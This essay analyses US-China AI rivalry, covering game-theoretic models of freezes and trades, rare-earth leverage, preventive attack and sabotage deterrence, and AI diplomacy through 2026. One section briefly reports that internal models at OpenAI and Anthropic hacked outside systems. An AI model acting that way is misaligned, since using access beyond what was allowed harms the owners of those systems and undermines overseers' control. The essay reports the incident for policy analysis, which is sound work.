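An AI lead will probably take some years to change industry. Chan says American companies lead the world in self-driving cars and have some of the best software for controlling robots, but may struggle to build robots in large numbers because China has the stronger supply chain. This obstacle would matter less if AI greatly sped up the construction of factories and power plants.

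The freeze can also fail if the shifts run at different speeds. In a three-period version, the AI shift arrives in the second period and the industrial shift in the third. Without a deal, the American total is 1.1, then 1.3, then 1.1. In the second period, the United States can break the AI terms while China is still too weak in industry to respond. It then gets 2.4 over the last two periods, or 2.3 after losses from rivalry, compared with 2.2 from keeping the deal.

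The two countries could write this temporary advantage into the agreement, but they would have to predict when it would begin and end. And if the AI lead gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, China might never get the chance to catch up in the third period.

### Frontier models and wide adoption

The United States and China seem to disagree about what will bring them power, although the discussion so far has treated them as valuing AI and industry equally. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the United States is betting that the most capable models will give it an unassailable advantage, while China is betting that adopting AI widely and building it into physical systems will matter more. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compares the American approach to sprints and the Chinese approach to a marathon. Jake Sullivan,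 President Biden's national security adviser, describes a Chinese "theory of power" based on production, scale and control of critical inputs.

Their spending fits this description. Chan reports that the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years. One Chinese company, Unitree, built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Developers also download Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Chan thinks China's approach partly reflects its shortage of chips and capital. If China had more of both, it might also spend more on the frontier.

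What the two countries value affects whether they want a freeze. The table shows totals per period, with each country giving one field double weight.

| What each country values | US, today's shares | US, after the shifts | China, today's shares | China, after the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fields equally | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The field where it is gaining, double | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
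| The field where it is losing ground, double | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

If each country cares most about the field where it is gaining, both would rather wait than freeze today's shares. They could still do better with a deal in which China accepts a larger American share of AI now and the United States accepts a larger Chinese share of industry. If each cares most about the field where it is losing ground, both want a freeze. If they can't agree on one, each has a reason to pressure the other before its own losses grow.

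The two bets can also leave no permanent division of shares that both countries would accept. An American who thinks frontier AI is decisive will expect industry to follow it, giving the United States a total of 1.3 after the shifts. A Chinese official who thinks adoption is decisive may expect the American total to be only 0.9. Counting both fields equally again, over two periods the United States then wants 2.4 and China will concede only 2.0. A permanent deal is possible only if their combined losses from rivalry would exceed 0.4. Linking the fields helps when one country's gains offset the other's, but not when each expects to win in both.

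### How strong is China's hold on rare earths?

China's most useful industrial leverage comes from rare earths, which go into the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China’s Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, its exporters have needed a licence for each sale of any of seven of these metals.

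China has already traded this leverage for concessions in other fields. After talks in London in June 2025, its commerce ministry said it would approve eligible exports if the United States lifted certain restrictions, Caixin Global (2025) reports. According to a CSIS commentary, these appeared to include controls on aircraft parts and chip design software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there would be no "quid pro quo" involving AI chips, according to Firstpost. That may have been true of the chips themselves, but a country that wants to make its own chips also needs software to design them.

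China widened its controls in October 2025, which led to that year's truce. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* expected Beijing to conclude from this that escalating had worked. *The Fault Lines in China's Power* (Ratner 2026) says Beijing had spent years identifying where it could put the most pressure on the United States, while Washington was not ready to respond in kind.

China's leverage over rare earths may not last. Camba (2026) argues in *The Burn and the Choke* that cutting off rare earths does the most harm at the start and then drives customers to other suppliers. After China's dispute with Japan in 2010, prices rose as much as tenfold by some estimates, and Japan responded by investing in mines and factories elsewhere. New Western plants could reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s, although Camba expects slower progress on dysprosium and terbium, two of the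 metals that still need licences. By contrast, he thinks American leverage over chips will grow, because each new generation of chips leaves China dependent again.

Camba is more persuasive about rare earths than about chips, because American chip controls have also pushed China to find substitutes. Chan reports that Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia held at least 90% of the market before 2023. Chinese chips are still worse, so the United States keeps much of its leverage for now, but like China, it is using some of that leverage up. CSIS's *London Calling* argues that each time either country uses such leverage, both have more reason to become self-reliant.

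American self-reliance in rare earths would make a linked deal harder to enforce. If withholding rare earths no longer hurts the United States in 2032, China can't use it to punish an American breach on AI that year. China therefore has some reason to use this leverage soon, though it could also try to preserve it by selling rare earths freely. In S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026), industry experts said that easier Chinese exports could threaten billions of dollars in American government investment in alternative suppliers. A deal that gave Americans cheap, reliable supplies might last longer because it kept them dependent, but that dependence would be hard to defend in Washington.

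### Waiting, fearing a closing window, or trading

Both countries currently seem to be waiting, while making a few small trades to keep the peace. The first pause in China's wider rare-earth controls lasted a year. In November 2026 China extended it by only two months, to January 10, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month but reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The two governments may prefer short truces because each expects better terms later, or their negotiators may simply need more time.

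If both governments are waiting, we should see more short renewals, and we should see each government refuse long-term limits in the field where it is gaining. Washington would resist limits on frontier models and Beijing would resist limits on its exports, while both kept talking.

A government that feared it was running out of time would try to stop the other's growth sooner than necessary, despite the harm to its own country. The United States might tighten chip controls even though it expected to lose access to rare earths, or China might cut off rare earths even though it would permanently lose customers. Spending on self-reliance is weaker evidence of this fear, because a patient government would want self-reliance too. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, which shows that Beijing has not given up on the field where it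 is behind, but not that it thinks time is running out.

A real trade across fields would last for years and put commitments on AI and industry in the same agreement. It would probably release a country from its obligations in one field if the other country broke its commitments in the other field. The most convincing sign of such a trade would be a country choosing to stay dependent on the other, for example if Washington cut its support for new rare-earth mines or Beijing let its companies rely on American chips again.

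A first test will come in January, when the rare-earth pause expires. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that a separate pause on restrictions covering other critical minerals ends on January 27. Another two-month extension would suggest more waiting. A lapse followed by new American controls would be worrying. A multi-year agreement that also covered compute would be the best evidence yet that the two countries can trade concessions in one field for concessions in another.

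## Would a state falling behind in AI attack or sabotage the leader?

A country that expects to fall behind in AI could try to stop the leader instead of waiting for worse terms. Under Powell's condition, a large and rapid power shift is enough to cause an attack, even if both sides see it coming. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that this is wrong when the rising state has to choose to build up its power, because the threat of attack should deter the buildup unless the state can hide it.

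### Visible buildups and hidden ones

According to Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Debs and Monteiro start by observing that economic growth alone rarely shifts power fast enough to cause a war. Japan and West Germany grew quickly in the 1980s, but they chose not to build powerful armed forces or nuclear weapons, and the United States never considered them security threats. A nuclear programme can shift power much faster, but it takes years to produce a weapon, and a stronger rival can attack in the meantime.

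Suppose A must give up the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize to start a weapons programme. Once finished, the weapons will move 0.4 of the prize from B to A. B can destroy the programme before then, in a war in which each state loses 0.1. If B can see everything A does, it will attack any such programme, because it would rather lose 0.1 than 0.4. A knows this and never starts one. If the weapons would move only 0.05, B would rather put up with them than fight, so there is no war in either case.

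Now suppose that B might not find the programme in time. If B attacks only when it has proof, A gains by starting a programme if B has less than a 60% chance of finding it. So B's spies don't have to be perfect to keep the peace. But if they would find a programme only 20% of the time, A is tempted to start one, and B learns little from finding nothing. B will attack without proof if it thinks the chance that a programme exists is above 25%, because the expected loss from waiting then exceeds 0.1.

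In the equilibrium of this game, where neither state can do better by changing its strategy, A starts a programme about 29% of the time. When B finds nothing, it attacks two-thirds of the time, and A has no programme in three-quarters of these attacks. If A has no programme, it would like to prove this, but it would make the same claims if it had one. Kocher's example is Iran, which says its nuclear programme is peaceful and would say so even if it weren't.

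### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their main example of a mistaken preventive war. The Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein was trying to build nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro argue that rational leaders can make this kind of mistake because they can't see what the other state is doing and may be unwilling to take the risk that it is arming.

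David Lake, another political scientist, objects that he can find no uncertainty in this case, since everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. Other critics cite a former CIA official, who said that President Bush had learned in 2002 that Iraq had none. Kocher replies that officials might have distrusted the source or given more weight to other evidence.

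Lake's objection may matter less for the decision to invade than it seems. In the example, B attacks whether it puts the chance of a programme at 30% or 95%. The expected cost of war also matters. If war would cost B 0.3 instead of 0.1, B would have to be 75% sure there is a programme before attacking. But Lake's objection weakens the hope that better information prevents mistaken wars, because leaders who are already certain may dismiss what inspectors tell them.

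Kocher thought the argument made an American preventive war against China unlikely. China had been a nuclear power since 1964. It would also need decades to build a navy that could operate worldwide, and other countries would see it happening. AI could produce the fast and partly hidden shift that he thought was missing. But in AI the stronger country, the United States, is the one building up, and China would have to attack a nuclear power to stop it. If attacking would hurt China more than American AI would, China will not attack even if it can see the whole buildup, and the United States would then have no reason to stop.

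### How much can China see?

Large data centers are visible from satellites. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, doubts that American developers' security is good enough to hide their technical progress from Chinese spies. He expects China to notice if AI starts to speed up its own development over months or years, although a breakthrough could still take China by surprise.

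It is harder to know what new AI will do to the balance of power. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They might watch American progress closely and still dismiss it. They could also mistake harmless progress for a threat. In the example, suppose B can see A's programme perfectly but doesn't know whether it will shift 0.4 of the prize or none of it. B will still attack if it puts the chance of the large shift above 25%, and may destroy a project that was no threat to it.

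Experts disagree about whether to shorten this period of uncertainty. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection of essays, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity is the main danger, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that racing quickly is itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's case seems to depend more on openness than on speed. A fast but secret race would give rivals less time to find out what the leader had built, and competition gives developers a reason for secrecy.

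RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty could also discourage leaders from taking great risks, such as an attack, because they wouldn't know how large or how close the danger was.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will not let a rival build superintelligence on its own. They expect countries to sabotage the project with cyberattacks, or to attack its data centers and power supply if necessary. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it couldn't survive. According to Delaney, they think this situation is already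 the default and governments should try to make it more stable.

The proposal resembles the deterrence that Debs and Monteiro describe, with sabotage in place of war. A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of war because carrying it out is less dangerous, but sabotage also does less damage. If a cyberattack would delay an American project by only a few weeks, the United States might accept the delay and carry on.

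Another problem is deciding how much American progress in AI should trigger a Chinese attack. A nuclear attack is a single event, but AI improves gradually, and the United States could keep adding compute in amounts too small to seem worth a crisis. Territory changes hands the same way in Fearon's model, in small pieces. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. No NATO country has said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before it opened fire, yet Russia would probably send more jets if it were sure that nobody would shoot. China could also make its limits clearer by starting with small attacks and pausing to negotiate.

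The threat also works only if American AI stays vulnerable. According to Delaney, a government that wanted this system would build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the strictest computer security so that rivals could see its progress and interfere with it. Few governments would accept this, especially as weak security would also help thieves and terrorists.

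Root (2026) models the same rivalry with game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, two countries that face each other only once sabotage each other. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared risks that build up over time, such as losing control of AI or letting it spread to dangerous groups. This suggests mutual sabotage could be a trap both countries would like to escape rather than a system worth preserving.

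### Could AI give one country a decisive advantage?

China has much less reason to attack if American AI can't give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. People who think it could provide such an advantage usually expect AI to take over AI research. A small lead might then grow quickly, and the leader could use it to hold back its rivals' AI, expand its economy and invent new weapons. Delaney adds that chip production and algorithms could still improve many times over.

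Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence might also develop slowly after AI matches human abilities, which would give other countries time to adapt.

In his contribution to the 2025 collection, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, or reliably shoot down the weapons that survived. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker can never rehearse the whole operation, and failure would be catastrophic. A country with 600 warheads would have 30 left after an attack that disabled 95% of them. If defences then stopped nine out of ten of those, three would still get through.

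Fearon thinks that even a country with a huge lead in AI and conventional weapons couldn't safely invade a nuclear rival. He worries more that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, or help people turn a society against itself.

His argument is convincing about invasion, but a country can lose a great deal without being invaded. Delaney counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party falls or if China stops being a great power. Nuclear weapons wouldn't stop the United States from outgrowing China many times over, and they are a poor defence against subversion. Still, the Soviet Union lost its position as a superpower and then broke up without attacking the United States. A government may well prefer even a steep decline to a nuclear war.

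Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. An overwhelming advantage would let the United States get its way while losing almost nothing. With a merely decisive advantage, the United States could defeat China but might lose cities or valuable trade in doing so, which could give it good reasons to leave China alone.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that fear of a disarming attack could lead a country to strike even if such an attack were technically impossible.

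### What a Chinese leader would have to believe

Delaney breaks the case for effective Chinese sabotage into three premises and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Main reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States builds superintelligence | About 70% | China's nuclear weapons would probably still deter an attack |
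| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | About 60% | China would fear escalation, and might hope to catch up instead |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | It might think China was bluffing, or continue in protected sites |

Together these estimates give a chance of about 25%. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. None of these figures is the chance of war, because the second premise could come true through cyberattacks alone and the third assumes that the two countries avoid a war.

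The first estimate looks high. For it to be right, Chinese leaders would have to take superintelligence seriously, expect the United States to build it well before China does, and doubt that their nuclear weapons would protect them. Some may come to believe all this as AI improves, but Delaney himself thinks the Chinese establishment may find such speculation hard to accept.

China would have good reason to distrust American promises of restraint, since the United States has sometimes overthrown governments that it thought threatened its core interests. Such promises could therefore help only a little. But distrust doesn't make an attack worthwhile. Chinese leaders would be ordering strikes on American soil to prevent something that might never happen, and no two nuclear powers have ever fought a major war directly.

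On the third, Delaney thinks most Americans care far more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. China could make it easier for the United States to back down by offering to slow its own AI. But American leaders might not want to look weak, and Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Moving AI to underground or scattered data centers would keep it running, but would take time and money.

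A Chinese leader would also have to compare different kinds of attack. Suppose the leader sees a 30% chance that American AI will leave China disempowered, and thinks a nuclear war would be as bad as disempowerment. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Cyberattack | Missile strike on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the danger it removes | A tenth | Half |
| Reduction in the chance of disempowerment | 3 points | 15 points |
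| Added chance of nuclear war | 1 point | 20 points |
| Worth it at a 30% danger? | Yes | No |
| Worth it at a 60% danger? | Yes | Yes |

With these numbers, the leader would need to see more than a 40% danger before ordering a missile strike, but only a 10% danger before ordering a cyberattack. The missile strike would become less attractive if the United States made its data centers harder to destroy. If the strike removed only a fifth of the danger, it wouldn't be worth the risk even when the danger was 60%. Frelinger and Mueller recommend a strategy of resilience for this reason.

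### The RAND estimate of war

Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses three scenarios to study what might lead a country to start a war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of tasks. RAND's version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

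The leader may be more dangerous than the laggard. A country that alone has AGI can only lose ground as others catch up, so it is like a declining state at the height of its power. It would also know what AGI can do, while a laggard would have to guess. American leaders who expected to be ahead for only a year might be tempted to stop China from ever catching up.

The paper also ties the risk to what leaders believe about AI. According to the newsletter Import AI, this creates a dilemma, because governments should understand powerful AI before it arrives, but leaders convinced that it will change everything may be more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant seems worse, since they might then learn about it suddenly during a crisis.

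Burdette and Demelash's conclusion is compatible with Delaney's 25% because they estimate the risk of war, while he also counts sabotage that stops well short of war. There are no similar past cases on which to base either estimate.

### What happened in the war games

In the game Intelligence Rising, players compete to build advanced AI, typically in four teams that represent technology companies and governments such as China's and America's. They gather researchers, data and compute, and decide how to use what they build. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that government teams that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say they have become more concerned about this over time.

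Katzke and Futerman cite the game as evidence that a race to superintelligence could lead to war. They say runners-up "regularly" end up in direct military conflict, while Axios wrote "sometimes". The runners-up feel justified in fighting because no treaty guarantees their autonomy once the leader deploys its AI.

We can't use the game to estimate how likely an attack is. Its designers wanted to explore possible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so they had reason to include dramatic scenarios. Players know that transformative AI is possible in the game, whereas real leaders would need convincing. Players also risk nothing by starting a war, and may want an exciting end to the day. The conclusions come largely from what the people running the games noticed.

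The game is better evidence about what national leaders would do once they accepted Delaney's first premise. Players who believe that the leading state is about to gain power over them seem to think of attacking. The game is also some evidence that a treaty might help, although a game in which players had a treaty would be a better test.

### Sabotage is more likely than war

Theft is probably the most attractive response for China. It is quiet, it rarely leads to war, and it improves China's AI instead of only making American AI worse. It also gives China less reason to attack, although China would have fewer chips than the United States to run a stolen model on.

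Economic pressure is likely too, because China has already used its control of rare earths to win concessions. China can apply this pressure openly and stop when it gets what it wants.

China could covertly sabotage American AI companies through cyberattacks, which governments already treat as fairly normal, or by hiring criminals to cut cables or damage the power supply. Delaying the whole American industry for six months this way would be hard because several companies are working on similar models at many sites. Secret sabotage is also a poor threat, because a developer that blames a failed training run on a software bug has no reason to slow down. To deter the developer, China would have to hint that it was responsible, which would increase the risk of retaliation.

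Taiwan is harder to judge. Its factories make most of the advanced chips that American companies design, so a blockade could slow American AI without an attack on American soil, but existing data centers would keep running. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China and a blockade stopped American growth completely, China would still need more than three years to catch up, even if its own compute doubled every year. China would also lose access to many foreign chips. AI is therefore a weak reason for China to act against Taiwan, though it has others. If a war began there anyway, attacks on American data centers would become much easier to imagine, as Delaney notes.

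An open attack on the American mainland is the least likely response. It would bring the greatest risk of nuclear war, and China can try almost everything else first. For the same reason, China is less likely to assassinate AI researchers than to hack their computers.

This ranking could change if the gap grew quickly while better security stopped China from stealing American models, because China would then have fewer ways to keep up and less time to use them. Evidence that AI could find hidden submarines or mobile missile launchers would be more alarming, because it would weaken Fearon's main reason for expecting restraint. Chinese leaders might respond first by building more warheads or keeping them ready to launch. Either step would suggest that they had begun to doubt their deterrent.

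## Has American strength brought China closer to a deal?

McGuire predicts that China will take limits on AI seriously once it is far enough behind. American and Chinese officials have had five main meetings on AI since 2024, which offer a rough test of his prediction and of the alternatives.

### The 2024 talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). Washington refused to trade chips for safety commitments. The dialogue achieved little, and there was no second round while Biden was president.

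China was probably further behind in AI during the Geneva talks than it is now. On one index of open-weight models, the gap was widest in late 2024, at nearly ten months. If a wide gap were enough to make Beijing negotiate, the talks should have gone better. But Chinese officials may have expected to catch up soon, or may not yet have thought AI was very dangerous. Singer thinks China now takes the danger more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's.

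Biden and Xi did agree on one point in Lima in November 2024: humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States had already made a similar pledge with Britain and France and had urged China to match it. China gave up very little by agreeing, because the statement didn't limit its AI research or its arsenal, so it could have accepted the statement whether it was ahead or behind in AI.

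### Beijing, May 2026

Shortly before Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities experts had missed for decades. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Beijing first suspected American hype, or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. She says it then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed.

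Lee's account is the best evidence that American strength made China more willing to talk. But it concerns what American AI could do, not how far behind China is, which is the subject of McGuire's argument. The gap could stay at eight months while both countries' models became much more dangerous. Lee adds that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leapfrog the United States, so it will probably want rules and faster development at the same time.

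The Trump administration had its own reasons to put AI on the agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks, and Singer expected Chinese models to have abilities like those of Mythos soon.

Trade may explain China's interest just as well. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. The summit's main institutional results were a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Fudan University (2026), a sympathetic observer, credits the summit with moving AI into a more practical framework for dialogue, which is still a modest achievement.

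### The September agreement

In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside systems. That summer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which some took as a sign that the American lead had shrunk to weeks. Both countries therefore had new reasons to talk before Xi visited Washington in September.

China set out its conditions in a post by state television. One of its conditions was that the two sides distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The Center for American Progress also describes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This proposal was vague, but potentially the most substantial from either government. The American proposals were narrower. Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and suggested that AI companies in both countries police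 themselves and share information.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent pressed for a channel to handle AI incidents the weekend before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI discussions within trade consultations. Trump and Xi then agreed to the channel and to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

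Both governments put these commitments and several about trade in writing. They agreed to keep working to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China agreed to buy American coal. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also extended the trade truce by two months and planned a memorandum on preventing military crises. Neither government said what would count as an AI incident or what it would have to tell the other.

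The American and Chinese accounts used different names for the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and says both leaders agreed to use that term. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it "artificial intelligence" throughout.

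Washington refused to go further. Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

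Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that the agreement covered "any military decisions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish might violate the first version but not the second.

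Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention military AI. It reports, as Xi's own view, that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already used almost the same words in October 2023. Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments published it.

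BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed on basic AI guardrails but doesn't specify them. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

It's also unclear what became of the dialogue planned for November. The Korea Times had suggested that the "next exchange" would be the presidents' meeting, but ABC News described a separate dialogue about AI. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

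The new chip controls didn't stop Xi from meeting Trump, which supports McGuire's view that the United States can apply pressure and keep talking. But there is no sign that the controls won a concession on AI, and three days was too short to expect one.

### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

When Amodei called for slower AI development in September, China's foreign ministry described such calls as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer attributes this response partly to China's opposition to American containment, and thinks Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies find serious dangers in their own models.

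Qi's Global Times article, which Sputnik reprinted as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), gives the fullest version of the Chinese objection. In it, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua says American companies want to stop their competitors from catching up. He predicts that "no company will actually slow down", because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Li Yong, a trade researcher, thinks talk of runaway AI gives companies an excuse for huge investments that haven't yet produced an overwhelming lead.

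These critics are right that Amodei's plan would preserve an American lead. But the July incidents happened whatever his motives were, so this doesn't mean the danger is invented. Ma's prediction also supports verification, since companies that could check on each other would have less reason to keep racing.

The Global Times also cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A difference in test scores can't be converted directly into months, but it suggests the gap has nearly closed. Bessent, by contrast, said after Shenzhen that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If these statements reflect what the two governments privately expect, each may think waiting will improve its terms.

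But the article is from a state-run newspaper, and the specialists it quotes work on telecoms and trade. Chinese AI developers have been more pessimistic about catching up, and Xi's own view is unknown.

Opposition to a slowdown also hasn't stopped Beijing from talking. On September 28 the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to keep discussing AI with the United States. When a reporter suggested that the new dialogue reflected the American preference for a narrow focus on safety, Guo repeated China's view that the United Nations should be the main forum, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service. China had accepted a more limited arrangement than it wanted, without giving up its broader position.

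### What changed in 2026?

Trade diplomacy explains the timing best. The 2024 dialogue and the 2026 talks both came after the two presidents had begun trying to calm relations. In 2026 Bessent was handling both AI and trade, and Beijing had a truce to protect. But trade doesn't explain why the two governments chose to discuss AI rather than something easier.

The July incidents fit the content of the September agreement, whose most concrete promise was a channel for incidents, but they can't explain why AI was already on the agenda in May.

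If Lee is right about Mythos, American advances help explain Beijing's interest. That doesn't show that a growing lead helped, because most estimates of the gap were smaller for 2026 than for 2024. McGuire could fairly reply that nobody has tried his policy yet, since for most of 2026 the United States was still licensing chip sales and allowing Chinese companies to rent compute abroad.

Chinese advances may explain why Washington wanted the channel. Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, and he would have had less to worry about if those models were weaker. This complicates McGuire's strategy, because the United States might ask China for less if it were much further ahead.

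All four changes happened within a few months, and any of them could have led to an agreement that required as little as September's did. Suppose someone starts out thinking that American strength and trade diplomacy are equally likely to explain China's behavior. If American strength had a 60% chance of producing the September agreement and trade diplomacy a 70% chance, the agreement should lower that person's confidence in the American strength explanation only from 50% to 46%.

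An offer to give up something important would be much more informative. Suppose China offered to let American inspectors into its largest data centers. If, to use invented numbers, American strength had a 20% chance of producing that offer and trade diplomacy only 2%, confidence that American strength was the cause should rise from 50% to 91%. Neither government has yet offered to give up much.

Washington has not offered China a mutual slowdown, so Beijing has had nothing to accept or refuse. Its response would depend on the terms. If China expected to catch up, it would refuse to freeze the present gap, however worried it was about AI. If it also refused a temporary slowdown that let it narrow the gap, that would suggest deeper distrust or little fear of the technology.

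### What would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| American advances | China offers costly limits as its developers fall behind, without asking for trade concessions | The gap passes a year and China offers nothing new |
| Chinese advances | Washington asks for more after strong Chinese releases | Washington presses just as hard when China is far behind |
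| AI incidents | The two governments use the channel after a serious incident and then expand it | A serious incident passes without contact |
| Trade diplomacy | AI talks stop when the truce lapses and resume when it returns | AI talks continue through a new trade war |

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they may decide what happens to the tariff truce. If trade relations break down but the two governments keep talking about AI, trade diplomacy will look much less important than it does now.
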